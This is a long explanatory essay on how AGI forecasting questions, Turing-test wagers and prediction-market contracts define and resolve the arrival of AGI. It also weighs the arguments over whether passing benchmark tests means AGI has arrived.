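The superforecasters gave a date before 2035 only about a 5% chance, which now looks too low. By October 2026, models had passed the exam, and GPT-6 Astra had played through three levels of *Montezuma's Revenge* with the game paused while it thought. Current models can probably solve the programming problems too. But nobody has shown a system passing the two-hour conversation, which may be the hardest requirement, so the low estimate could still be right.

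The Forecasting Research Institute's later reports don't settle whether to trust the superforecasters or the experts. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that AI progress on benchmarks was faster than expected. But *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and the climate as well as AI.

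A survey after the tournament gives better evidence of whether the tests capture AGI. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, and the median expert 25%. Yet the superforecasters who answered the survey had given AI an even chance of passing the listed tests by 2060. They evidently thought that a machine could pass a two-hour interrogation, an expert-level exam, a programming test and an Atari game while still being far from replacing workers. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and Hadshar found other inconsistencies in the answers, but the difference is too large to dismiss as carelessness.

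### A bet that the question is too weak

The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* lets people bet on the same worry. It stood at 76% in a copy from April 2026. The market's outcome depends on its creator's opinion of whatever system settles the Metaculus question, so 76% isn't the probability that AGI will arrive, or that it won't.

Manifold's description offers a rough guide in which a system counts as general if nothing fundamental would stop it from running a company, developing new medicines, going to the moon or fighting a war. It may still need more computing power and resources to do these things. This is a far higher standard than the four criteria, and most individual people would fail it too, though they can learn and organise.

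The market resolves YES if its creator finds it absurd to call the system AGI, and NO if he is comfortable doing so. If he is undecided, he may cancel the market or settle it at a percentage, probably the average from a poll of a couple of AI safety researchers he likes. The price therefore reflects both the chance of YES and the possibility of a percentage settlement. A price of 76% could come from traders who expected a 60% chance of YES, an 8% chance of NO and a 32% chance of a settlement at 50%, since 0.60 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.76.

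Only seven people appear to have traded in this market, with tiny amounts of play money. A single trader could have moved the price a long way, and anyone who thought the price was wrong might wait many years to profit from betting against it. The 76% is better evidence that a few interested people share the creator's doubt than that the doubt is correct.

Barnett himself came to see the strong question as outdated. He wrote another Metaculus question that drops the exam, the programming problems and the model car, and keeps only a harder version of the conversation.

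## Questions that rest on one long Turing test

Barnett's later question relies on a single open conversation, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing first described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

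Turing thought that questions and answers could cover almost any field of human endeavour. The sample questions in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* ask for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two large numbers and a chess move. Typed messages also hide the body, which Turing liked because he did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition. By that standard, a test of intelligence should not include the strong question's model car.

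### What "long, informed, adversarial" requires

Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* opened in July 2022. Barnett called it a clearer and more thorough definition of AGI in a comment on a post that had cited his earlier, now outdated question. It is clearer at least in giving a pass mark.

The new question defines each adjective in its title:

- In a *long* test, the AI communicates with judges for at least two consecutive hours.
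- In an *informed* test, the judges and the human participants all have an expert understanding of current AI and of the ways it fails.
- In an *adversarial* test, the judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants do their best to show that they are human. They all fail together if the AI passes.

A single two-hour session might count as "long" even if ten judges took turns and spent only 12 minutes each, because the AI would still have talked with judges for two hours. Metaculus' administrators could reject such a test as badly designed, but the text doesn't clearly rule it out.

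It is also unclear how much harder the "informed" requirement makes the test. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute experiment, reports that judges who said they knew more about language models were not consistently more accurate. But those judges rated their own knowledge, and experts who had spent months looking for ways to make models fail would probably do better.

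The question resolves to the date someone publishes a credible document showing that an AI passed, so a forecast includes any delay before someone runs the test, as with the Atari game.

### Five humans and ten judges

An AI passes if at least half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants. With ten judges and five human participants, it passes if at least five judges each rate it more human than at least one participant. The judges don't have to agree on which participant seemed less human.

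The AI can therefore pass even if half the judges correctly identify it. Judges who could not tell the AI from a human would put it last one time in six, so it can be caught three times as often as chance would predict and still pass. If the judges decide independently, a perfect imitator would pass about 99.8% of such tests.

The same rule is much harder to satisfy with only one human participant. At least half the judges must then rate the AI as more human than that person, and with ten judges a perfect imitator would achieve this only about 62% of the time. Barnett's criteria don't specify the number of humans or judges, so two careful organisers could get different results for the same machine.

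The low bar makes some sense given the question's other requirements. Even among people trying to prove they are human, someone will seem the least convincing, and the AI only has to do better than that person.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

The best-known long Turing test is the subject of a 2002 bet. The software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass it by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet against him. It was the first bet on Long Bets, which the Long Now Foundation runs for long-range predictions. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the stake at $20,000, which goes to the winner's charity.

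*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person they both accept (or their stand-ins) chooses three judges and three human participants. Each judge conducts separate two-hour text interviews with the computer and each of the three humans, for a total of eight hours per judge and 24 hours in all. The humans and the computer may invent life stories.

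The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three humans. The ranks below are an invented example.

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
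| Human A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Human B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Human C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the first two judges also declared the computer human, it would meet the first condition, but it would fail the second because its median rank only matches Human C's. Barnett's question is easier for the machine to satisfy, since half the judges would only have to rate it more human than one of the three humans. On the other hand, the wager's rules don't require the judges to know anything about AI.

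The rules also require at least three trials, each with its own round of interviews, but it's unclear how many the computer has to pass. A computer with a 50% chance of passing each of three trials would pass at least one about 88% of the time and all three about 13% of the time. The committee will have to decide how many passes are required, and two of its members are the bettors or their representatives.

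Kurzweil has been wary of early claims of victory, even though they would help him. In 2014, contest organisers announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published a conversation with it, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

### What forecasters expect

In Manifold's market *AGI When?*, traders bet on the year in which an AI system will exist that could pass a "high quality, adversarial Turing test". The market's description lists Barnett's question and the wager as possible criteria. Manifold uses the market for the large countdown clock on its AI page.

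The table gives recent forecasts for each test.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett's question (Metaculus) | October 2025 | median of 10 May 2029 |
| Kurzweil wins the wager (Metaculus) | October 2025 | 85% |
| Kurzweil wins the wager (Manifold) | July 2025 | 60% |
| "AGI When?" (Manifold) | March 2026 | "expected" year of 2036 or 2038 |

In February 2025, the Metaculus median for Barnett's question was 4 December 2028. It moved about five months later over the next eight months, during which GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute test. Forecasters evidently either didn't see that result as a big step towards the long test or thought other news outweighed it.

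The 85% for the wager comes from *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), another question Barnett wrote for Metaculus. That figure is hard to reconcile with the forecast for his long test, where the middle half ran from November 2026 to October 2033. Those forecasters put the chance of a pass before 2030 between 50% and 75%, probably near the low end. The difference may partly be because a foundation has committed to holding a test for the wager, while nobody has to organise Barnett's.

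Manifold's traders put Kurzweil's chances much lower than Metaculus forecasters did. Manifold's question, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, resolves only when the Long Now Foundation announces a winner, so traders may have allowed for the chance that a capable machine never takes the official test.

### Whether "2046 expected" is a forecast

A copy of the "AGI When?" page saved in May 2026 shows "2,046 expected". There are good reasons to ignore this figure, though someone could easily read it as a prediction that AGI will arrive in 2046.

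The figure is an average of years, weighted by the probability of each, but the market's description defines it as the community's median, which can be very different. One trader noticed this when the page showed 2031 even though the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median at 2029 or earlier. According to the comments, the last option, 2049, also covers later years, but the page counts it as exactly 2049. A few people who doubt that AGI will come this century can therefore shift the average a lot.

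An average of 2046 would also imply that traders put the chance of a pass before 2030 at no more than about 15%, even if all the remaining probability were on 2049. Traders are unlikely to have moved from 62% to 15% during a period of rapid progress in AI.

The page is missing comments from February 2026 that appear in copies saved in March, so the figure is probably older than its May date suggests. Two copies of Manifold's page saved on the same day in March also show different years, 2038 and 2036. Moving ten percentage points of probability from 2029 to 2049 would shift the average by two years, and a trader complained in an older copy of the page that one person could swing it significantly.

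It is unclear whether the 2046 figure came from a lopsided bet or a display fault. Either way, it isn't the median the market was set up to find. Even the March figures are not very informative, because a market with equal probability on every year from 2026 to 2049 would show an average of 2037 or 2038.

### What a long conversation can show

A long Turing test resists contamination because the judges make up their own questions. Dawkins (2026) argues in *Is AI the next phase of evolution?* that the longer and more searching the questioning, the more a pass should convince us. He was writing about consciousness, but the argument works better for ability, because ability shows in the answers.

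A developer could prepare a model for a long Turing test by hiring people to interrogate it for thousands of hours and training it on their verdicts. The model would learn to withstand interrogation, which is a narrower skill than general intelligence but a broader one than answering exam questions.

The more serious objection, which Worswick's question about Norway raised, is that the test rewards imitation. In Turing's specimen exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, 105,621, comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would give itself away. When Dawkins asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the sonnet on the Forth Bridge that Turing's interrogator requests, it wrote one in a couple of seconds and followed it with versions in Scots, Gaelic and the styles of several poets. No human participant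 could do that, so a judge would identify the machine immediately.

A model trained to behave well could give itself away as a machine here too, as in the strong question's test. One trader on Manifold thought a "well-behaved AGI would be easy to detect". Another sold his shares in early 2026 because he thought somebody would have to build a leading model that would pose as a person, which could delay the result for years.

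A third trader replied to this kind of complaint by saying that Turing and Kapor both knew the test was biased against the machine. On this view the bias is intentional, because it removes any doubt about a machine that passes. This is the best defence of the test, but the bias also makes the test a poor way to tell when AGI arrives. If failing is only weak evidence against AGI, AGI could exist for years before any machine passed.

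A pass would also leave some doubt, because two hours of conversation can't show whether a system could run a project for six months, learn a new job or control a robot. A system might pass and still fall short of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Hernandez Orallo, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, argues that intelligence tests should be neither pass-or-fail nor modelled on humans. The test in Barnett's question is both, although a question that has to resolve to a date can hardly avoid being pass-or-fail.

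### Who would run it

Nobody seems to have published a Turing test in which each judge had two hours with the machine. The Finnish games with GPT-5.2 came closest. They lasted up to 100 minutes but didn't use expert judges.

The wager's rules let Kurzweil or another committee member call for a test before 2029 if they find the money for it. Three trials would take 72 hours of the judges' time and 54 hours of the human participants'. Paying them $200 an hour would cost about $25,000, more than the stake. The Long Now Foundation can refuse to hold more than two early sessions.

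An AI company could easily afford this but would have little reason to do it. It would have to build a version of its model that falsely claims to be human for hours, then publish proof that it fooled experts. Long Bets appears committed to a final test in 2029, though its rules don't oblige any company to supply a model that is good at posing as human. One trader on Manifold thought the bet would most likely end with Kurzweil or Kapor conceding without a test.

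## Questions settled by an announcement or a vote of experts

Some forecasting questions avoid the trouble of organising a long Turing test by not requiring any test. They resolve when a company, the question's creator or a panel of experts says that AGI has arrived.

The drawback is that some of the people whose statements can help settle these questions benefit from saying that AGI is here. The exact wording of the questions began to matter in September 2026, when OpenAI's president came close to declaring GPT-6 Astra to be AGI.

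### The rules of the announcement markets

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays out if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and Kalshi relies on OpenAI alone to verify this. The one-sentence rule appears in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that resells the contract. In April 2026, traders put the chance at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

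The rule doesn't define AGI, so OpenAI could use any definition it liked. It also doesn't specify who has to make the announcement. A post on OpenAI's website would count and an engineer's remark on a podcast presumably wouldn't, but it is less clear whether an executive's statement on stage would.

Kalshi took more care with its contract on whether *any* company will announce AGI. According to Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, the company must state outright that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "AGI-level" and "near-AGI" don't count. Kalshi will accept evidence from the company, American securities filings or any of 19 news organisations.

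But almost any firm could settle the contract with a press release, whatever its software can do. A private company qualifies if at least two of the listed business news sources have covered its finances or profile, and a great many start-ups meet that condition.

In June 2026, traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These figures imply that if no company has claimed AGI by the end of 2028, the chance of a claim in 2029 or 2030 is only 25% (9 points out of the remaining 36). That is odd if the figures are about technology, because AI will presumably be more capable by then, so a claim should be easier to make. Perhaps few people trade the later dates, or perhaps traders think companies will either use the term soon or stop using it.

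Polymarket's contract covers only OpenAI and only 2026. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket's trades, reproduces the contract's rule, which requires OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" to announce that it has created an AGI. Polymarket will rely mainly on official information from OpenAI, but will also use "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* gives the rule a C because the rule names several sources without saying which one prevails if they disagree.

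Polymarket leaves the decision on the outcome to a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. On this contract, only approved users can propose one. The answer stands if nobody challenges it in time. If someone does, the decision can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency, some of whom may have bet on the outcome.

### What OpenAI's president said

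OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026. At the news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that in a couple of years people would look back and date the creation of AGI to about this time. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model." He also said he thinks "we're there", and TechSpot (2026) reports that he declared the start of the "AGI era".

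Business Standard points out that OpenAI itself made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called AGI an irrelevant marketing term.

The table applies the wording of five markets to Brockman's remarks. Two are Manifold markets that no longer applied by September 2026, but their rules show how much the outcome can depend on a few words. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* counts a claim by a top executive and gives Altman and Brockman as examples. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* counts official communications at the model's release, including "statements from key executives".

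| Market | What has to happen | Would Brockman's remarks count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | Probably not |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially and explicitly states that it has achieved AGI | Probably not |
| Polymarket, OpenAI | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | Arguable |
| Manifold, OpenAI in 2025 | OpenAI or a top executive claims to have achieved AGI | Probably, if the rule had covered 2026 |
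| Manifold, GPT-5 | OpenAI states at the release that the model has achieved AGI | Arguable, if the rule had covered Astra |

The Polymarket contract is the most likely to cause a dispute. Brockman, as the company's president speaking at its own launch, was surely an official representative, but it is less clear that he announced anything. "It might be about this model" is a guess about what people will say later. "We're there" is much closer to a claim, but he offered it as his own opinion, and an announcement usually means the company has taken a position.

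News reports would not have settled the matter. According to Live Science's headline, OpenAI claims that we have entered the AGI era, while Business Standard distinguishes Brockman's view from the company's. A trader on either side could therefore cite a published article, and the rule doesn't cover conflicting reports.

Kalshi's stricter contract is easier to apply. Announcing an "AGI era" is not the same as stating that OpenAI has achieved AGI, and neither is using the phrase "AGI-level". The remark "we're there" is harder to judge because it clearly refers to AGI in context, but a cautious judge would probably want an official statement from the company.

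It is unclear how prices moved after the launch, or whether anyone tried to settle the Polymarket contract as Yes. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, the stock market reacted little when Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said three days after the launch that AGI had arrived. Investors already knew about Astra, and calling it AGI would not have changed their estimates of any company's profits.

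Brockman's remark also shows that the date of an announcement can differ from the date of the achievement. If OpenAI declared in 2028 that Astra had been AGI all along, Polymarket's contract would already have paid out as No, and Kalshi's would count the announcement as a 2028 event. The weak question avoids this mismatch by backdating its resolution.

### How much the prices tell us

By June 2026, only 504 traders had used Polymarket's contract, exchanging about $78,000 in total, or roughly $155 each. The latest 25 entries in Struct's list cover six days and add up to less than $300, and the largest is for $104. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million in one week, more than 100 times the AGI contract's total.

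The contract was trading at about 12% in June. At that price, someone certain that OpenAI would make no announcement could buy a No share for 88 cents and collect a dollar at the end of December, a return of almost 14% in under seven months. Either traders thought an announcement was possible or too few of them were looking, and it is hard to tell which because the market is so small.

The people who know most about OpenAI's plans aren't supposed to bet on them. Kalshi's rules for the any-company contract ban anyone who holds material nonpublic information, and Drew writes that companies are scrambling to stop employees from betting on what they learn at work. There are good reasons for such bans, but they make the price less informative here than in a market on the weather, because a company decides whether to make an announcement, and a handful of executives may know about it weeks before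 anyone else.

### Reasons to announce and reasons not to

For years OpenAI had reason to be careful with the term "AGI" because its agreements with Microsoft, its largest investor, contained clauses that depended on whether OpenAI had achieved it (Jacobs, 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*). In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

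In the Manifold market on whether OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025, one trader pointed to reports that the company needed $100 billion in profits before it could declare AGI, and concluded that a claim was years away. Another replied that OpenAI "just have to claim it" for the market to resolve as Yes. Both traders reasoned sensibly about the question without needing to know anything about the state of AI.

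*Impact of the AGI Agreement Termination on Microsoft and OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that the AGI agreement ended in April 2026. If so, this reason for caution had weakened or disappeared by the time Astra launched. The end of the agreement could have raised the chance of an announcement without any change in what OpenAI's models could do.

Nvidia's incentives are simpler. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, sells more chips if AI grows quickly and governments leave it alone, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang credited Astra with achieving AGI and promised 400,000 more of the chips that train such models. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns. Erik Gordon, a business professor whom Axios interviewed, agrees that Huang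 is "talking his own book" but thinks he is also a sincere optimist.

Huang's statement would not settle Kalshi's any-company contract, because the announcing company has to claim the achievement for itself and he credited OpenAI's model. He had come closer in March 2026, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." That is almost the wording the contract requires, but "we" more naturally meant the AI industry than Nvidia, and an interview answer is hardly an official announcement.

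Fridman's question to Huang also defined AGI unusually, as an AI system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said this was possible now, but noted that Fridman hadn't said the company had to last. He then said there was zero chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia. Someone who read only the headline would have thought he was claiming much more.

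Altman's dismissal of the term creates the opposite problem. A company whose chief executive thinks "AGI" is irrelevant may never announce it, even if its models come to do most people's jobs. It might announce something that sounds grander instead. According to Business Standard, Altman had used the word "singularity" by mid-2026 to describe the current situation. The word usually refers to a period when AI improves technology too fast for people to predict what comes next, but announcing a singularity would not satisfy a contract about AGI.

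### Markets that one person judges

A question can avoid companies' incentives by letting someone without a product to sell decide the answer. On Manifold that person is usually the market's creator. The creator of the market on "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 explained that a system would count only if he believed it qualified and a majority of industry experts agreed.

Manifold's traders asked the question's creator about cases that the description didn't cover. One asked what would happen if nobody ran the Loebner test but experts thought that a system would pass. The creator answered that his own belief and the experts' agreement would be enough. The trader then asked about a system that experts called weak AGI but that definitely could not solve the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The creator doesn't seem to have replied, though his general rule implies a YES. Anyone who had bet on NO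 because of that game, as at least one trader had, was therefore relying on a condition that might not apply.

They also disagreed about which way the experts would err. The trader who refused to bet compared asking industry experts about AI with asking car salesmen about their cars. The creator expected the experts to be too cautious. He had bet on NO himself, so he had a play-money stake in an outcome he would decide.

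The market stood at 29% in March 2025. The creator planned to resolve it on 1 January 2026, but it is unclear how he did so. NO seems much more likely, since most experts were not calling any model AGI at the time.

Brockman's remarks would not have been enough for a YES under these rules either. He is an industry expert, but so are the people who run ARC Prize, and they said they were not claiming Astra was AGI despite its record scores on their test. The rules didn't list which experts to poll, so the creator could have found a majority for YES or for NO.

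The person who judges a question can also leave. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* is one of a series of Manifold markets, one for each year up to 2048, created by a user called RemNi. It resolves YES if somebody creates and publicly announces a system that can in theory do any intellectual task a person can, and that learns quickly and from experience. RemNi then deleted the account, which left traders arguing about what "learns quickly" meant, with nobody to settle it.

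A trader and Manifold moderator called dreev proposed that the series copy the site's "AGI When?" market and use a demanding Turing test. Several traders objected. One had bet on NO because he thought a Turing test was a poor criterion. He assumed the market would resolve YES only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another argued that judges who knew AI models' weaknesses would fill the test with trick questions, which many people would also fail.

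They considered another standard, the "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that can take over a job done from home. A trader objected that this was also too easy, because a system could replace a programmer on one project even if it couldn't learn from experience, an ability RemNi's description required.

The moderator disclosed that he had bet heavily on NO. He thought an AI could pass the Turing test more easily than it could meet the remote-worker standard, so choosing the Turing test would hurt his own bets. He admitted that he leaned towards it partly so that nobody could accuse him of bias, but favoring a rule because it would lose him money is also a bias. In November 2025 the market stood at 1.1%, so the definition made little practical difference that year, though it could make a large difference for the later markets in the series.

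### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters whether most members of its expert panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of such agreement at 80%.

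The Institute also asked when this would happen, assuming that it happens before 2100. The median year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. In the Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given a much later date than experts, although that question defined the milestone differently.

The experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. They give an 80% chance that the panel agrees before 2100, and half of that chance falls before 2050 (0.8 × 0.5 = 40%), so the overall chance reaches 50% only after 2050. This calculation is rough because it combines the medians of two separate answers, but the difference between 40% and 50% is too large to ignore.

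Brockman's opinion would have almost no effect on this question. Even if he sat on the panel, he would have one vote, and the other members could cite the definition to disagree with him. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra completed 41.4% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business workflows, which is far short of outperforming nine in ten professionals in every office job.

A panel with a written definition is the best of these designs for measuring what most people would recognise as AGI. No single company can settle the question, and members don't have to agree on their own definition. But the word "every" in the definition sets an extremely high bar. If AI outdid nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants but not the best negotiators, a panelist who followed the definition would have to say no. Many panelists would probably say yes anyway, because people would already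 be calling the system AGI.

The panel of 2050 will also include people who aren't on it today, and they may judge an AI system by what they have grown used to. Experts who have worked with very capable systems for twenty years could notice the systems' failures more than their successes, or could think AGI arrived long ago. A forecaster therefore has to predict both the technology and the standards of the people judging it.

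In April and May 2026, the Institute surveyed its panel, which estimated a roughly 44% chance that it would agree by 2050 that AGI exists. Around the same time, Kalshi's traders put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030 at 44%.

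## Whether passing the tests meant that AGI had arrived

In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the weak question's four criteria as met. The same month, four researchers argued in *Nature* that AGI already existed. Some critics reply that tests like these are poor evidence of general intelligence. Other people accuse these critics of changing the definition whenever a machine gets close to meeting it.

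These arguments conflate three claims: that machines met the tests, that the tests were bad, and that people changed what they meant by AGI. All three could be true at once, but each needs its own evidence.

### The case that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who wrote the *Nature* essay, work in fields from philosophy to computer science. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who tested GPT-4.5.) They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can, according to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

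They assume that people have general intelligence. No person knows everything or masters every field, so general intelligence can't require that. We also infer it in other people from how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. If the same kind of evidence counts for machines, we only have to ask whether there is enough of it.

In UC San Diego's account of the essay, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in a Turing test. The second is gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary science, which few humans ever produce. Chen and his co-authors think that current models have reached the first two levels, and that refusing to call them AGI would hold them to a standard that almost every person fails.

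The same argument applies to the forecasting questions. People wrote the criteria in advance, machines met them, and nobody demands more of humans before calling them intelligent.

The weak question's criteria date from January 2020, but someone later removed the limit on SAT exams, and the strong question lost its minimum score for each subject. Both edits made passing easier, whereas "moving the goalposts" usually means making it harder. As of October 2026, nobody had shown a single system passing every test on either list, so anyone who argues from these lists can only say that machines have nearly met the criteria.

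Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* makes an earlier version of the argument that does not depend on test scores. It compares language models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and often broke down, but that people could program for many different purposes. Later computers improved on its speed, memory and reliability. On this view, a model's mistakes don't matter much once it can attempt nearly any task. That is a reasonable use of the word "general", but the weak question also required scores of 90% and a system that passes "reliably".

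### Whether to judge machines as we judge people

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, rejects the comparison with people. He imagines a lookup table that lists a suitable reply to anything anyone could type. The table would pass every typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Maudlin thinks we can infer intelligence from a person's behaviour because we know that she has a human brain and presumably does what we do. We don't know this about a machine that engineers built to produce the behaviour. Similarly, he says, a glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations.

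When another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, would persuade him, Maudlin said that performance alone would not. If he is right, no list of tests could show that AGI had arrived, and nobody could settle a forecasting question about it without knowing how the machine worked. The position is coherent, but most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know what machines will be able to do. A lookup table that answered every question well would matter to them whether or not it was intelligent.

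A second objection, from Will Conner, also on Daily Nous, is that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Chen and his co-authors concede that current models don't do this, but argue that the Oracle of Delphi only replied to questions and would still count as intelligent. Conner thinks this hardly addresses the problem. The weak question's tests don't measure this ability either, since each gives the system a task.

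In response to complaints that models hallucinate, or make up false statements, the essay points out that people have false memories too. One commenter replied that a professor can usually tell you which of her answers to distrust, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This objection is easier to investigate than Maudlin's because it concerns what the machine will do next.

### What an exam score predicts

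An employer who hears that an applicant did well on a mathematics exam can infer that she would probably do well on other mental tests, since people who do well on one tend to do well on others. She can also almost certainly remember what a manager told her yesterday and work out what a colleague does and doesn't know. The exam didn't need to test these abilities, because nearly everyone who can pass it has them.

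People who write exams for humans leave out abilities that every candidate has and concentrate on those that separate one candidate from another. A machine that takes the same exam may lack the abilities they left out. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored higher than almost nine in ten students on the mathematics section of the SAT, but it could not remember anything from one conversation to the next.

Each of the weak question's tests might be a good sign of wider ability in a person but a much poorer one in a language model, even if there was no cheating and the questions were new to the model. This is the main reason to doubt that the tests measured general intelligence.

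Some evidence does suggest that strong results in one field indicate ability in others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies which found that many abilities of AI systems rise with the amount of computing used in their initial training. A model that does unusually well in mathematics is therefore probably better than older models at law as well. But these correlations only compare models with each other. They can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because the models don't differ in it.

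Colbourn thought that a system that passed the whole checklist could also do many other things. That is probably true, but it is hard to know which things.

### High scores and odd failures

In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 was very good at fixing bugs in real software. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, it solved about 3% of a set of abstract puzzles on which ordinary people average 60%. That weakness has probably gone, given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2.

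OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of language models, wrote in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that users were posting ridiculous errors within hours. He said a week without such errors would have impressed him. Collections like this prove that a model makes these mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how often, because people go looking for mistakes and share the funniest ones.

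Hallucination rates are more useful because testers measure them for successive models. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for avoiding hallucinations. Live Science reports that OpenAI's internal tests put Astra's rate at 4.2%, down from 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found a drop from 92% to 51%. The two tests can't be measuring the same thing, but Astra still hallucinated in both, though much less often than its predecessor.

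Artificial Analysis also found that Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents. A person who became much better at unfamiliar games would not normally get worse at reading a long report. So models' abilities are still uneven in 2026, although some gaps have closed.

Marcus judged Astra more favorably than GPT-5. In December 2025, he argued in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* that language models would probably never bring the revolution their developers had promised. gleem's forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI* reproduces the main points of his September 2026 "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra", in which he called Astra's results impressive. He felt vindicated because the model builds explicit symbolic models of the games it plays, an approach he had urged for nearly a decade.

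But he wrote that the key question was how robust this ability is, and that nobody outside OpenAI knew. He suspected that Astra would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and would do best where someone can check the answer. He labelled the post very tentative.

ARC Prize is much harder to dismiss as a professional sceptic, because it described Astra as a step change and admitted that it had misjudged how efficiently machines would play. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it had thought that machines might need many more moves than people to solve an unfamiliar game, but Astra needed about half as many moves per level as people did.

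Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently, but its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike running a shop or raising a child. ARC Prize and Marcus therefore both doubt the tests' construct validity, because success on closed problems may not predict success on open ones.

### Ten abilities instead of four tests

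Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult at mental tasks. To avoid picking tests by instinct, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. They take ten broad abilities from it and give each one 10% of the total score, so 100% means AGI. They deliberately leave out physical skills.

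| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | commonsense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
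| Long-term memory storage | learning from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
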